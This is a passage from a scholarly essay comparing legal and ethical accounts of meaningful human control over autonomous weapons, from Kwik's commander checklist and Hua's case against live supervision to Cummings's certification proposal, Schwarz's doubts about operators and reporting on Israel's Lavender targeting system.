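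Davidovic also shows why it is a mistake just to count the people involved. She imagines a program that is better than humans at recognising lawful targets. During tests, the operators distrust it whenever lights flash in a corner of the screen, or when the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but is not. The designers remove these misleading details, and the operators then correctly agree with the program. The results improve, but the designers have also made it easier for operators to accept whatever the program recommends. An operator who later approves a target may be exercising much less independent control than it seems.

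If designers decide what the operator sees, the operator's approval is not an independent check on the designers' work. A longer chain of human decisions may therefore catch fewer mistakes than expected, which complicates both Ekelhof's account and Trabucco's. A useful taxonomy would have to record how the different forms of control affect one another as well as who exercises them.

### Kwik: an ordered set of steps for the commander

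Jonathan Kwik of the University of Amsterdam is more optimistic that commanders can use the concept. For *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), he collected official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 and looked for what they had in common. He thinks the many lists of criteria seem to conflict mainly because they present each item separately. When he arranges the items in the order a commander would deal with them, they fit together much better.

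Kwik builds his framework around a "Deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon. This is usually the officer who assigns weapons to targets, so in Ekelhof's example the Deployer would be a commander, not the pilot. The pilot's ignorance therefore does not show that control was missing.

The first element, *awareness*, requires the deployer to understand the weapon, the place where it will operate and how each will affect the other. Kwik repeats a well-known story about a program that seemed to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones but had apparently learned to tell cloudy skies from sunny ones. A commander who knew only the program's accuracy score would not have understood the weapon. Understanding how the weapon and the place affect each other includes knowing how the enemy might deceive or disrupt the system.

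The next step is *weaponeering*, the choice of whether to use a particular weapon. Kwik considers it the most powerful form of control, because a commander who doubts that the weapon can be used lawfully can choose another.

If the commander goes ahead, *context control* limits what the weapon can do. The commander can restrict its targets or munitions, turn off its ability to learn in the field, confine it to a certain area and time, or keep civilians out with a cordon. Context control may also include a live link that lets an operator supervise the weapon and intervene.

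*Predictability* follows from awareness and context control, so a commander who does not fully understand a weapon can compensate by using it in a smaller area or for less time. *Accountability* comes at the end, because the earlier steps show what the deployer knew and decided. Kwik then adds a final step that his sources rarely mention, studying the results of an attack to plan the next one.

Kwik's steps are a good reply to the claim that the concept ignores military practice, because they follow the targeting cycle and a commander could use them as a checklist. Under these steps, the people in Ekelhof's chain also have someone to report to. That person can be hard to choose, since in NATO's cycle the joint force commander approves the target and its match with a weapon, while a subordinate commander plans the mission in detail. Kwik allows for more than one deployer, but then they must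 agree on who checks what.

Kwik is less successful at settling the main disagreements. Some of his sources insist on a live link to an operator and others reject it as a legal requirement, so he includes it with a warning that opinions differ. Crootof's State Y and State Z have much the same dispute. He gave every source equal weight, whatever its authority, so the framework records proposals rather than legal requirements. He says further work must establish how much transparency a weapon needs and how much intelligence a commander has to gather. He also leaves out design and development, where Trabucco finds some of the most important decisions.

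Kwik believes his framework offers "an elegant solution" to the accountability gap. Awareness and predictability establish what the deployer knew, while the choice of weapon and the limits on its use connect the deployer to the harm. A commander who knew of a weakness and still sent the weapon into a town could hardly blame the machine. The framework works well for holding reckless commanders accountable, but not the careful ones in Crootof's example. If they followed all of Kwik's steps, the record would make it easier to find out what happened, but it would also help show that they were not guilty.

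### Launching the radar hunter

In the attack on the radar beside the apartment block, much of the targeting cycle Ekelhof describes works normally. Political leaders have approved air defences as a target set, analysts have supplied the radar's signal, planners have drawn the search area and a commander has approved the launch. But unlike in the F-16 mission, the target list contains a type of radar rather than a particular one, so nobody knows the radar's location or can check what is next to it.

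After launch, the munition finds a radar and engages it without help. A person would normally consider the law and collateral damage between those two steps, but here that assessment is missing unless planners made it in advance for the whole area. Ekelhof's approach is useful because it identifies the missing decision and the people who could have made it, for example by mapping inhabited buildings and removing those places from the search area. But distributed control does not require the commander to cancel the launch if they have not done this.

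Trabucco would also look at the developers, who could have included a data link or a way to mark places that the munition must not attack. The operator cannot observe or stop the munition after launch, so in practice only the developers and the commander have any control over the attack.

Davidovic, who discusses Harpy itself, sees no significant moral difference between choosing one target and drawing a box around several, as long as the person defines the targets in the box using "equally good data". The data may be equally good for the radar, but not for its surroundings, because someone attacking a known radar could find out about the apartments much more easily. Davidovic mentions worries that Harpy cannot assess collateral harm, and uses enemy ships in her own comparison to keep that problem small. The ICRC (2026) reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against radars,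 but generally where civilians are absent or excluded, unlike in this launch.

Kwik would ask what the commander knew before launch. The commander may understand the receiver very well and have allowed for decoys and radars that switch off, but knowledge of the area is the weak point. Kwik treats a loitering munition's time in the air as something the commander can control, so the simplest answer might be to limit the search to ten minutes over ground a drone has just surveyed. If the commander cannot do that, Kwik's framework allows the commander to choose another weapon.

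Kwik's framework does not specify how thorough the survey must be or whether the munition needs a data link. If the commander ordered no survey and the strike killed people in the apartments, investigators could easily identify the omission using Kwik's steps. If the survey was careful but still missed the building, they could at least trace the mistake to a particular analyst or photograph.

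## Tim McFarland and Shin-Shin Hua: the law may not need live human supervision

Trabucco counts developers among the people who control an autonomous weapon. The legal scholar Tim McFarland goes further and argues that the software they write is itself a means of human control. He made this argument in 2018 on the ICRC's law and policy blog, where outside authors do not speak for the organisation. Two years later Shin-Shin Hua, a lawyer and research affiliate at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that supervising a weapon that learns might make it more likely to break the law. Neither thinks that humanitarian law always requires a person to watch or approve an attack. Both therefore need good evidence that a weapon will behave lawfully without a person doing so.

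### Control exercised through software

An autonomous weapon contains a computer that processes information from sensors and operators and sends instructions to the rest of the weapon. McFarland points out that people wrote the computer's software. Unless something malfunctions, that software determines when the weapon attacks and how it responds to changes around it. The weapon is therefore carrying out a process that people defined earlier, and McFarland calls this human control even if nobody can watch or intervene at the time.

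On this view, a commander who picks an autonomous weapon over a manual one is still leaving the decision to people rather than handing it to a machine. People using a manual weapon decide during the attack, whereas people using an autonomous one define a process beforehand and then activate a weapon that may attack as a result. McFarland accepts that this can change the kind of decision people make. Operators might still choose individual targets, or they might set something closer to a policy and rely on the software to apply it.

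McFarland and Crootof's State Z both count programming as control, but only State Z treats the original programming as enough. McFarland thinks control is meaningful when people take whatever measures are necessary, human or technical, to keep the operation within the law and the commander's intent. Some operations may need a person to approve each attack, while others may need nobody after launch. He thinks armed forces should use autonomous functions only as far as they can show that those functions stay within those limits. One of the questions Roff and Moyes had listed for negotiators was how far people can program control into a weapon. McFarland's answer is that it depends on what the program can reliably do.

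This condition matters more than the point about who wrote the software. Suppose a programmer writes code that makes a weapon attack a random vehicle among those its camera detects. Although people have defined every step, neither the programmer nor the commander knows which vehicle the weapon will hit. People control the weapon in the sense that they wrote its instructions, but that control is not meaningful. McFarland has a good reply to the worry that a machine will take decisions away from its operators, but that reply gives a commander no reason to trust a particular weapon. The commander also has to make legal judgements using software written by people who may have had a different battlefield in mind.

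Some arguments for involving a person have little to do with control, such as the claim that being killed by a machine offends human dignity. McFarland suggests that states persuaded by these arguments could require a minimum level of human involvement as a separate rule. This would make the debate clearer, because tests could show that a weapon rarely hits the wrong target but could not settle whether a machine should choose the target at all. Of Amoroso and Tamburrini's three reasons for human control, the person's role as a fail-safe would remain part of control, and their role as a moral agent would fall under the separate rule. The disadvantage is that more governments support one phrase covering both concerns than two rules that each have opponents.

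### Weapons that learn

In a comment on McFarland's post, a reader objected that programmers might control a weapon until it started to learn, but could hardly control what it learned afterwards. McFarland appears to have replied that developers would have to limit in advance what the weapon could learn, and verify and validate the learning software like any other program to make sure that it did not lead to undesired behaviour.

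The reply left open whether developers must anticipate every change in a weapon's behaviour or only keep that behaviour within acceptable limits. It also left open whether lawyers must review the weapon again each time it learns something significant or could review the learning process once. It acknowledged that the answers could change the debate.

Setting limits is more realistic than anticipating every change, but some limits are much easier to program than others. Developers can stop a drone from leaving a given area, however much it learns about the enemy's movements. They would find it harder to stop the drone from learning a false association between enemy fighters and, say, white pickup trucks, because nobody can list every such association beforehand.

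Weapons also differ in how they learn. Developers usually train a system by adjusting a very large number of numerical settings until its outputs fit the training examples. They write the training procedure and select the examples but do not choose each setting, so people only partly wrote the rules the weapon follows. If training stops before the weapon enters service, testers can examine the same version that soldiers will use, but a weapon that keeps learning in the field may soon differ from the version they tested.

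In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, the law professor Russell Buchan (2026) answers the second question by requiring a new review when a weapon changes materially. He rejects the view that reviewers must examine AI weapons continuously, although Australia's official guide extends the review of autonomous weapons into their time in service. Buchan's test works well when engineers install an update, because someone knows that the weapon has changed, but if a weapon changes itself, someone has to notice the change before the test can be applied.

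McFarland later took a more demanding view of what people need. In a summary of his 2022 article *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, he says that those responsible for an attack must keep the practical ability to meet their legal duties. They need enough information about the attack and the weapon's interaction with its surroundings, and enough ability to affect the weapon's behaviour as circumstances change. He treats this as risk management, because complex software may behave unexpectedly, automated systems tend to fail when they face problems their developers did not prepare them for, and a failure may continue if nobody can intervene.

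This still does not require a live link to every weapon. McFarland notes that armed forces use missiles that nobody can steer in flight and leave mines unattended for long periods. But the 2018 post mainly emphasised that people can exercise control through software, while the later work places more emphasis on what a person can find out and do when the software gets something wrong.

### Hua: a supervisor might cause more harm

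Military theorists often divide a decision into four stages: observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Machines have long helped with observing and acting, by detecting possible targets and delivering the weapon. In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Hua (2020) considers a future weapon that also orients and decides, which means it interprets the situation and chooses a course of action.

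A weapon that follows "if X, then Y" rules could not do this well, because nobody can write a rule for everything that happens in a battle. Hua therefore turns to two kinds of machine learning. Deep learning finds patterns in raw data, including distinctions that a human trainer could not put into words. Reinforcement learning systems improve by trial and error. Her main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, surpassed human players and found moves that people had not considered.

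Hua thinks such methods make it difficult for a commander to predict what the system will do with a new input and to explain afterwards why it did what it did. Many writers conclude that people cannot meaningfully control these weapons and should not use them. Hua draws a different conclusion, based on Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians.

The Protocol does not define constant care. Hua finds that it applies throughout an operation and requires what is feasible, but finds no rule that it requires a minimum level of human control. She treats meaningful human control as a way to help people comply with the law, not as an additional legal duty. Whether constant care requires a supervisor then depends on whether the supervisor helps to spare civilians, which Hua, following the law professor Peter Margulies, considers "an empirical question".

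She gives several reasons why the answer might be no. A learning system could process far more intelligence than a person and update its plans without waiting for reports to pass between levels of command. A supervisor could often spot odd behaviour in a simple program, but might not recognise a mistake by a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. Software that explains its recommendations would help only somewhat, because the explanations leave things out and take time to read.

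Margulies would let a weapon act without approval in some cases, as long as a person could always override it. Hua thinks even this might be too much control. In her example, a weapon plans to strike target X, which would cause ten civilian casualties. A supervisor overrides it and picks target Y, which seems more obviously lawful but would cause more casualties. (The article prints "less than ten" for Y, which must be a mistake, because the argument depends on Y being worse.) Hua concludes that the duty of constant care would require the armed force to insulate the weapon from human control.

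The logic is sound if the weapon's estimates are better, and Crootof's floor, which rules out readings of human control that increase civilian harm, would support the same conclusion. But the supervisor, unlike Hua's readers, does not know the casualties from both attacks. Whether to allow overrides depends on their results over many attacks. Suppose a weapon would make 20 bad choices in 1,000 attacks. If supervisors correct 10 of them but turn 15 good choices into bad ones, the total rises to 25 and overrides do harm. If they correct 15 and spoil only 5, the total falls to 10, and removing the override would double it. Nobody can tell which case applies without testing the weapon with and without its supervisors.

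Hua also pays little attention to the more specific duty in Article 57 to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A commander who deliberately removes every means of intervention must rely on the weapon to respond to new information. If a headquarters learns from an intercepted telephone call that a building is a shelter, but the weapon has no access to the call, better calculation by the weapon will not stop the attack.

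David Akerson, a legal scholar whom Hua discusses, objects that when autonomy replaces human input, the force that owes the duty of care can no longer exercise it. Hua can reply that commanders exercise care by choosing a weapon they have good reason to expect will spare more civilians. That reply is reasonable, but her whole position then depends on the commanders' reasons for that expectation.

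### Predictable compliance instead of supervision

Hua would regulate how people design and test weapons that learn. She starts from a standard proposed by another legal scholar, Alan Schuller, that a weapon's compliance with humanitarian law must be reasonably predictable. If it is, nobody needs to approve the attack immediately before it happens. Developers have to predict only the behaviour that matters legally, and they can limit the damage a weapon can do through its physical design as well as its program. But they may not delegate so much to the computer that people can no longer ensure the weapon meets the standard.

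Hua adds that testers must study the operators as well as the weapon. Operators may trust a machine despite signs that it is failing, which is automation bias, or reject a correct choice because it looks strange, which Hua calls "reverse automation bias". She therefore wants tests that vary the operators as well as the terrain, the weather and the number of civilians. This is one of her most useful proposals because it would produce the figures needed to decide whether overrides help, and it applies just as well to weapons that people supervise.

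Hua's second addition is less convincing. She thinks weapons should at least be reasonably predictable, and that developers should make compliance as likely as feasible. Soldiers under fire may not have time to compare every option, but a machine might, so precautions that are not feasible for a soldier could be feasible for a weapon. The weapon would give each possible outcome a value, multiply that value by the outcome's probability, and choose the action with the best total. Hua expects the extra programming to cost very little.

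The programming might be easy, but somebody has to decide how much weight each outcome gets. A weapon programmed only to minimise civilian casualties would never attack. If the program also counts destroying a target as a benefit, it needs a rule for weighing military advantage against civilian lives, which the Protocol does not supply. It also needs a rule for risk. Suppose one attack has a nine in ten chance of killing no civilians and a one in ten chance of killing twenty, while another would certainly kill three. The first would kill fewer civilians on average, two rather than three, but a commander might reasonably avoid it because it could kill twenty. Developers could program a rule for such choices, but they would then be making a legal and moral judgement for attacks they know nothing about.

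Hua was writing about future weapons, and she acknowledged that deep learning in targeting only assisted human operators at the time and that a fully autonomous system might need "impossibly" large sets of data. Her expectation that machines would become more capable has held up better than her account of how they learn. She often describes machine-learning weapons as "constantly" learning, but constant learning is a design choice. Developers could let a program teach itself in simulation, as AlphaGo Zero did, and freeze its settings before anyone used it in battle.

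Go also suits machine learning unusually well. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a program can play millions of games and find out who won each one. An army cannot repeat an air strike a million times, and it often does not know how many civilians it killed. Hua suggests that facial recognition could help a weapon distinguish combatants from civilians, but a face can at best show who someone is, not whether that person is taking part in the fighting.

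### Certifying the weapon

In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". She uses two American mistakes to illustrate why.

In 1994, two American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A crew member on a surveillance aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but a colleague on the same aircraft who was talking to the pilots did not know this. In 1999, an American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb, killing three journalists. Intelligence staff had supplied the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a supply warehouse about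 500 yards away.

Cummings uses the helicopters to show how badly people can identify moving targets under time pressure. In 2019 she thought computer vision was even worse, and cited a deep-learning program that failed to recognise a school bus and a fire engine in unusual positions. She therefore wanted people to keep identifying moving or unexpected targets for now. For fixed and well-mapped targets, she thought a Tomahawk cruise missile already did better than a pilot.

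Cummings proposes two layers of certification. People would first certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Engineers and the military would then certify that the weapon can find and attack such a target better than a person could in similar circumstances, and can respond to changes. International standards would govern the tests, and manufacturers would lose their protection from liability for battlefield accidents. She thinks that if a weapon proved better than people at handling moving targets, armed forces would be obliged to use it.

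The Tomahawk is weak evidence for weapons that choose their own targets, because a person has already chosen the building it will hit. Cummings says that such missiles go wrong only when people pick the wrong target or enter the wrong information, but they can also fail mechanically. The embassy bombing shows a limit of certification. The bomb was accurate, and stricter certification would not have saved anyone, because the error was human. Certification replaces one human judgement with several earlier ones, which can also be wrong.

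Weapons reviews and the testing required by the American directive already provide part of what Cummings wants. She would add common international standards and a comparison with human performance. That comparison is demanding but imprecise, because the result depends on which people the testers choose. A weapon might outperform an exhausted pilot with three seconds to decide but do worse than a rested analyst with an hour of video.

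Certificates can also go out of date. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, American soldiers invalidate a weapon's legal review if they substantially change its intended use or expected effects. Troops in Ukraine now modify their equipment quickly, and the article argues that the centralised American process cannot keep up with that pace. A unit that rewrites a drone's targeting software overnight must either wait for a new certificate or fight with an uncertified weapon.

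### Wood: limits on use as a form of control

Nathan Wood (2026) of Hamburg University of Technology keeps the concept of meaningful human control but argues that no one has to exercise it during the attack. His example of a weapon with people out of the loop is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it out at night when farmers are unlikely to be driving. They can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, or add a camera where they expect both kinds of vehicle.

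Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that people need to be in the first. A weapon extends its user's will if the user understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and to limit the possible results. Wood compares it to a thermostat, which adjusts a room's temperature without anyone approving each change. He contrasts this with software whose users simply defer to its recommendations. Those users are in the loop but have, in his terms, offloaded their will.

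Wood's account is more practical than McFarland's because it describes what a commander can do with an imperfect weapon. It also resembles Kwik's context control. Wood rules out weapons that keep learning in the field, since their users could not rely on what they knew when they set the limits. He assumes that users are trying to obey the law.

Wood's threshold for control is low, however. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it in a criminally dangerous way. Control in this sense helps to establish who is responsible, but it does not prevent such attacks, as most supporters of the concept wanted it to. Wood relies for that on the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and on his requirement that users be competent.

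### The evidence these positions need

On Wood's account, a commander needs to know the weapon's weaknesses and whether the place of attack avoids them. Cummings has to compare the weapon with people who do the same task. Hua has to make that comparison too, but because she would sometimes remove the override, she also has to show that the weapon does better alone than with a supervisor, including in situations its developers did not foresee.

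A good test record is limited evidence that a weapon is reliable. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 1 per cent. Establishing a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 flawless trials. These results hold only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

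For this reason, *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) recommends asking whether a weapon is reliable for a given task and user, rather than in general. Engineers of driverless cars similarly define the conditions in which a car is meant to drive, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) draws on such research. Buchan gives the example of a vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately in rough conditions. Reviewers could approve it with a checklist for commanders.

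The case for reliability is strongest for weapons that look for equipment with a distinctive signature. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the mistakes of such weapons are fairly predictable, because users can work out which civilian objects match the target profile. It also says that machines can already recognise enemy uniforms and gestures of surrender. That is a considerable advance on what Cummings described in 2019, but recognising raised hands is still far from interpreting a whole battle and choosing what to attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes AI that takes over for the "last mile" of an attack within limits that people set beforehand, for example when a weapon loses contact with its operator. Both papers defend autonomy in much narrower machines than those Hua considers.

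In 2026, Buchan still finds serious obstacles for AI weapons more generally. Developers cannot always explain why a system works, so a good record of telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". The training data may be incomplete or biased. An enemy may disguise a school bus so that the system classifies it as a military transport. Hua used the difficulty of explaining these systems to argue that supervisors are of little use, but it also makes her alternative harder. If nobody can follow how the system reaches its outputs during an attack, reviewers cannot do so beforehand either, and have to rely on how well the tests represent the battlefield.

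Outsiders can seldom check whether they do, because most reviews are secret. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct them. An armed force may have excellent evidence that its weapon outperforms people, but other states would have to trust its claim. Buchan adds that reviewers who are not satisfied may have to require direct human control whenever the weapon is in use, which would bring back the live supervision that certification was supposed to replace.

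### The radar beside the apartments

The radar-hunting munition is fairly simple by these standards and does not learn. McFarland would say that people control it through the software, the target profile and the limits they set on the search. But the software cannot take account of the apartments. By the test in his 2018 post, control over this launch is meaningful only if people make up for this, for instance by surveying the area first. Judging by his later work, he would also ask whether anyone could learn of the danger during the two-hour search and act on it, which nobody could do without a data link.

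Hua's argument for insulating a weapon from its operators does not apply to this munition. She accepts that it may make sense to require that supervisors be able to intervene when a weapon follows simple rules, because they can understand it. She might therefore want a data link on this munition but oppose an override on a much more advanced one. An advanced version might recognise inhabited buildings and break off its dive. To justify launching it without a link, she would need evidence that it recognised them better than an operator watching a video feed, and that the operator's interventions would make matters worse.

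Under Cummings's scheme, people would have approved a type of radar but not this particular radar, and the munition would have to be shown to respond to unexpected events better than a person does. It cannot respond to a family on a balcony, so it might be certified for use on the open sea or at an evacuated front, but not in a town.

Wood would probably find that the commander had control, provided the commander understood that the munition would dive on any matching radar in the area, regardless of what was next to it. The strike would extend the commander's will even if it killed people in the apartments, but it could still be unlawful if the commander took too few precautions or accepted excessive harm. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* similarly treats anti-radar missiles as predictable weapons whose lawfulness depends on where and how people use them.

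The munition's test record would be of limited help with that judgement. Even if the munition had picked out the right radar in all 10,000 trials, the commander would still know nothing about who lived beside this one.

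## Elke Schwarz: people may be unable to control AI targeting systems

Hua thinks human supervision may make an advanced weapon perform worse, and would sometimes let the weapon work alone. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, also doubts that people can supervise such systems properly, but she sees this as a reason for militaries to hold back. She brought her argument into the legal debate in 2018 with *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog. She extended it in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021). In 2025, she and Neil Renic replied to Kevin Jon Heller, who thinks the usual reasons for requiring a human are weak.

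Schwarz follows the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in saying that people act as moral agents only if they see themselves as responsible, know enough to foresee the likely results, and reach the decision themselves without undue influence. She accepts that meaningful human control is a useful legal concept because it can secure a minimum of human involvement, but she objects that an operator could satisfy such a legal rule without being a moral agent in the full sense. This is a problem for Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want a person to approve targets partly so that a moral agent makes the decision.

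### How a tool affects its user's decisions

Schwarz thinks it is too simple to see a weapon as a tool that serves whatever purpose its user has, as people usually do. Her 2018 post compares a landline telephone with a smartphone. Both make calls, but the smartphone also changes what its owner pays attention to and how quickly other people expect an answer.

Her military example is ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles that aimed to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand. The software gives the operator a list of "objects of interest", and the army stresses that a person decides whether to fire. But the operator is choosing from that list, and Schwarz sees the operator as having become one component of a system designed for speed.

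### Trusting the machine too much

Schwarz's first reason for doubt is psychological. Drawing on Noel Sharkey, she distinguishes deliberate reasoning, which is slow and suits difficult decisions, from automatic reasoning, which people use for routine ones. Automatic reasoning ignores doubt and missing evidence, and people tend to fall back on it when they work with computers. This leads to the automation bias that Hua wanted testers to look for. Schwarz adds that when people cannot see how a machine works, they readily attribute intentions and expertise to it, and then behave like its students.

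She cites earlier research for this, including work by Cummings, but gives no error rates. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report error rates from a more recent experiment. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received randomly right or wrong advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

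The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Both percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public when the AI was wrong.

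They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a far more common error than over-trust. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with a correct answer and the cadet had nothing to change. The cadets should have received AI advice in about 519 of the easier rounds, and the analysis covers 516. Distrust can still be deadly, and Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

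One result counts against Schwarz's view that machines have a special authority. Across all rounds with advice, the cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1 per cent) as for an AI (6.5 per cent). The difference was larger between advisers the researchers described as extensively tested and trained (8.5 per cent) and those they described as still in testing and training (4.6 per cent). That difference is reasonable, because an operator should give more weight to a system with a better record.

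The experiment cannot show that military training made the cadets more careful, because they already knew more about AI than the public and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The exercise took 12 minutes online, and no lives were at stake. The AI was wrong about half the time, but earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently accurate. Kahn and colleagues also could not test errors of omission, where someone overlooks a danger because the software raised no alarm. Still, the cadets resisted wrong advice more often than one would expect if automation bias made control impossible.

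### What the operator cannot check

Schwarz's second reason for doubt is that the cadets could check the AI's advice by looking at the aircraft, while operators of real targeting systems often have nothing comparable to look at. She describes a neural network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow or grass around them, much as the tank-recognition program in Kwik's story relied on the background. An operator unaware of this would not know when to overrule the network.

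Schwarz writes that software recognises fixed categories such as chairs and birds fairly well but has more trouble with relationships such as friendship and enmity. It cannot take account of anything that nobody has recorded as data. She adds that an operator usually knows something about a human commander's background and prejudices, and so may notice when an order reflects them, whereas a bias in the software's training data is much harder to notice.

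Ekelhof's F-16 pilot could not check the intelligence behind the target either, so some of this ignorance is normal in war. But someone could ask the analysts what they had seen and why they believed it, whereas nobody can fully answer those questions for many AI systems.

Schwarz concedes that training might help, but engineers keep updating the software, so an operator's understanding of its weaknesses may soon be out of date. This is a problem for any military that relies on experienced operators, though a military could reduce it by updating the software less often or by retraining operators after each major change.

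### Speed and volume

Third, Schwarz expects faster computers to leave people even less time to intervene than a Phalanx crew has. She quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that with such machines "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off". Systems that recommend an action also create urgency by pushing the operator to act on the recommendation instead of thinking about it.

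Targeting has become much faster since she wrote. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit using the Maven Smart System needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had over 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders within minutes instead of hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

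The speed of an incoming missile leaves a ship's crew only a few seconds to respond. But when the target is a house, the time an analyst has to examine it depends largely on how many targets commanders want and how many analysts they assign.

### Lavender

Lavender is a program the Israeli military has used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. It is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, because it recommends targets but does not apply force. The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explain how it works in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). The software compares data on Gaza's residents, such as their phone use, movements and contacts, with data on a small number of confirmed militants. It then gives each person a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resemble the militants. Everyone who scores above a threshold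 that the military sets becomes a potential target.

Most accounts of how soldiers used Lavender come from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Officers did not have to examine why the software had chosen someone, and one of them spent about "20 seconds" on each target. The military knew the software was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

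The longer text in the AI Incident Database gives the source of both numbers. The twenty-second figure comes from one senior officer's description of his own work. In that time he checked that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in them. The likely collateral damage still had to be examined afterwards. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

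The error rate came from a manual check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war. Lavender had correctly identified the person as affiliated with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then approved its general use. If the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate could easily have been anywhere from 7 to 13 per cent. At 10 per cent, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people marked wrongly, and checking for a male voice would not catch any of the men among them. The rate may have risen later, because officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and the software then marked more police officers and civil defence workers.

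The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected harm of each strike. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

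The statement's claim about directives does not directly contradict the officers, because soldiers may not have followed the directives. The denial that the software makes predictions is harder to believe. Abraham also describes a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which an Israeli commander said of such a system, "We rank the results and determine the threshold".

Elizabeth Dwoskin's December 2024 investigation for the Washington Post, which the NZ Herald reprinted, supports parts of both accounts. Her sources said vetting a target took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. When the war began, the military reduced this to one, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any confirmation. At times they only had to establish that the target was male.

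Kahn and colleagues cite Dwoskin's article when they say that early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". The range of vetting times suggests that twenty seconds was not typical of the whole war, but Dwoskin's sources also described practices at least as careless as those in the original report. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military used these tools more for speed than for accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the military's systems. The 2026 documentary *NAZA* included more testimony from soldiers, and Overton's *What the film NAZA reveals about Israel’s bombing of Gaza* (2026) separates what was new in the film from what earlier reports had established.

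### Whether control was impossible or given up

If the officers' accounts are right, a person approved each attack but had almost no influence on whether the target was a militant. This would be level 3 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, since a program selected the target and a person had to approve it. Lavender therefore illustrates Schwarz's main point. A rule requiring only human approval would have changed nothing, although Amoroso and Tamburrini would object that these operators lacked the understanding their model requires.

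It is weaker evidence for her explanation of why this happens. The officer who checked for male voices knew he was not exercising judgement, because the army had told officers to treat Lavender's output much like an order. Kahn and colleagues argue that if a military instructs its personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decision-makers and not with an operator's automation bias. In their Lieber Institute post, Mako and Al-Thani blame the volume of targets for reducing review to "nominal oversight", but commanders also decided how much review to require.

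They could have required longer reviews. According to Dwoskin's article, about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If each worked eight hours a day, they could have spent an hour on every one of the 37,000 names in about fifteen days, or five hours on each in eleven weeks. At twenty seconds per name, they would have finished in under an hour. The comparison is rough because the soldiers had other targets to vet and the list kept changing. But it suggests that careful review would have been possible with a much slower bombing campaign.

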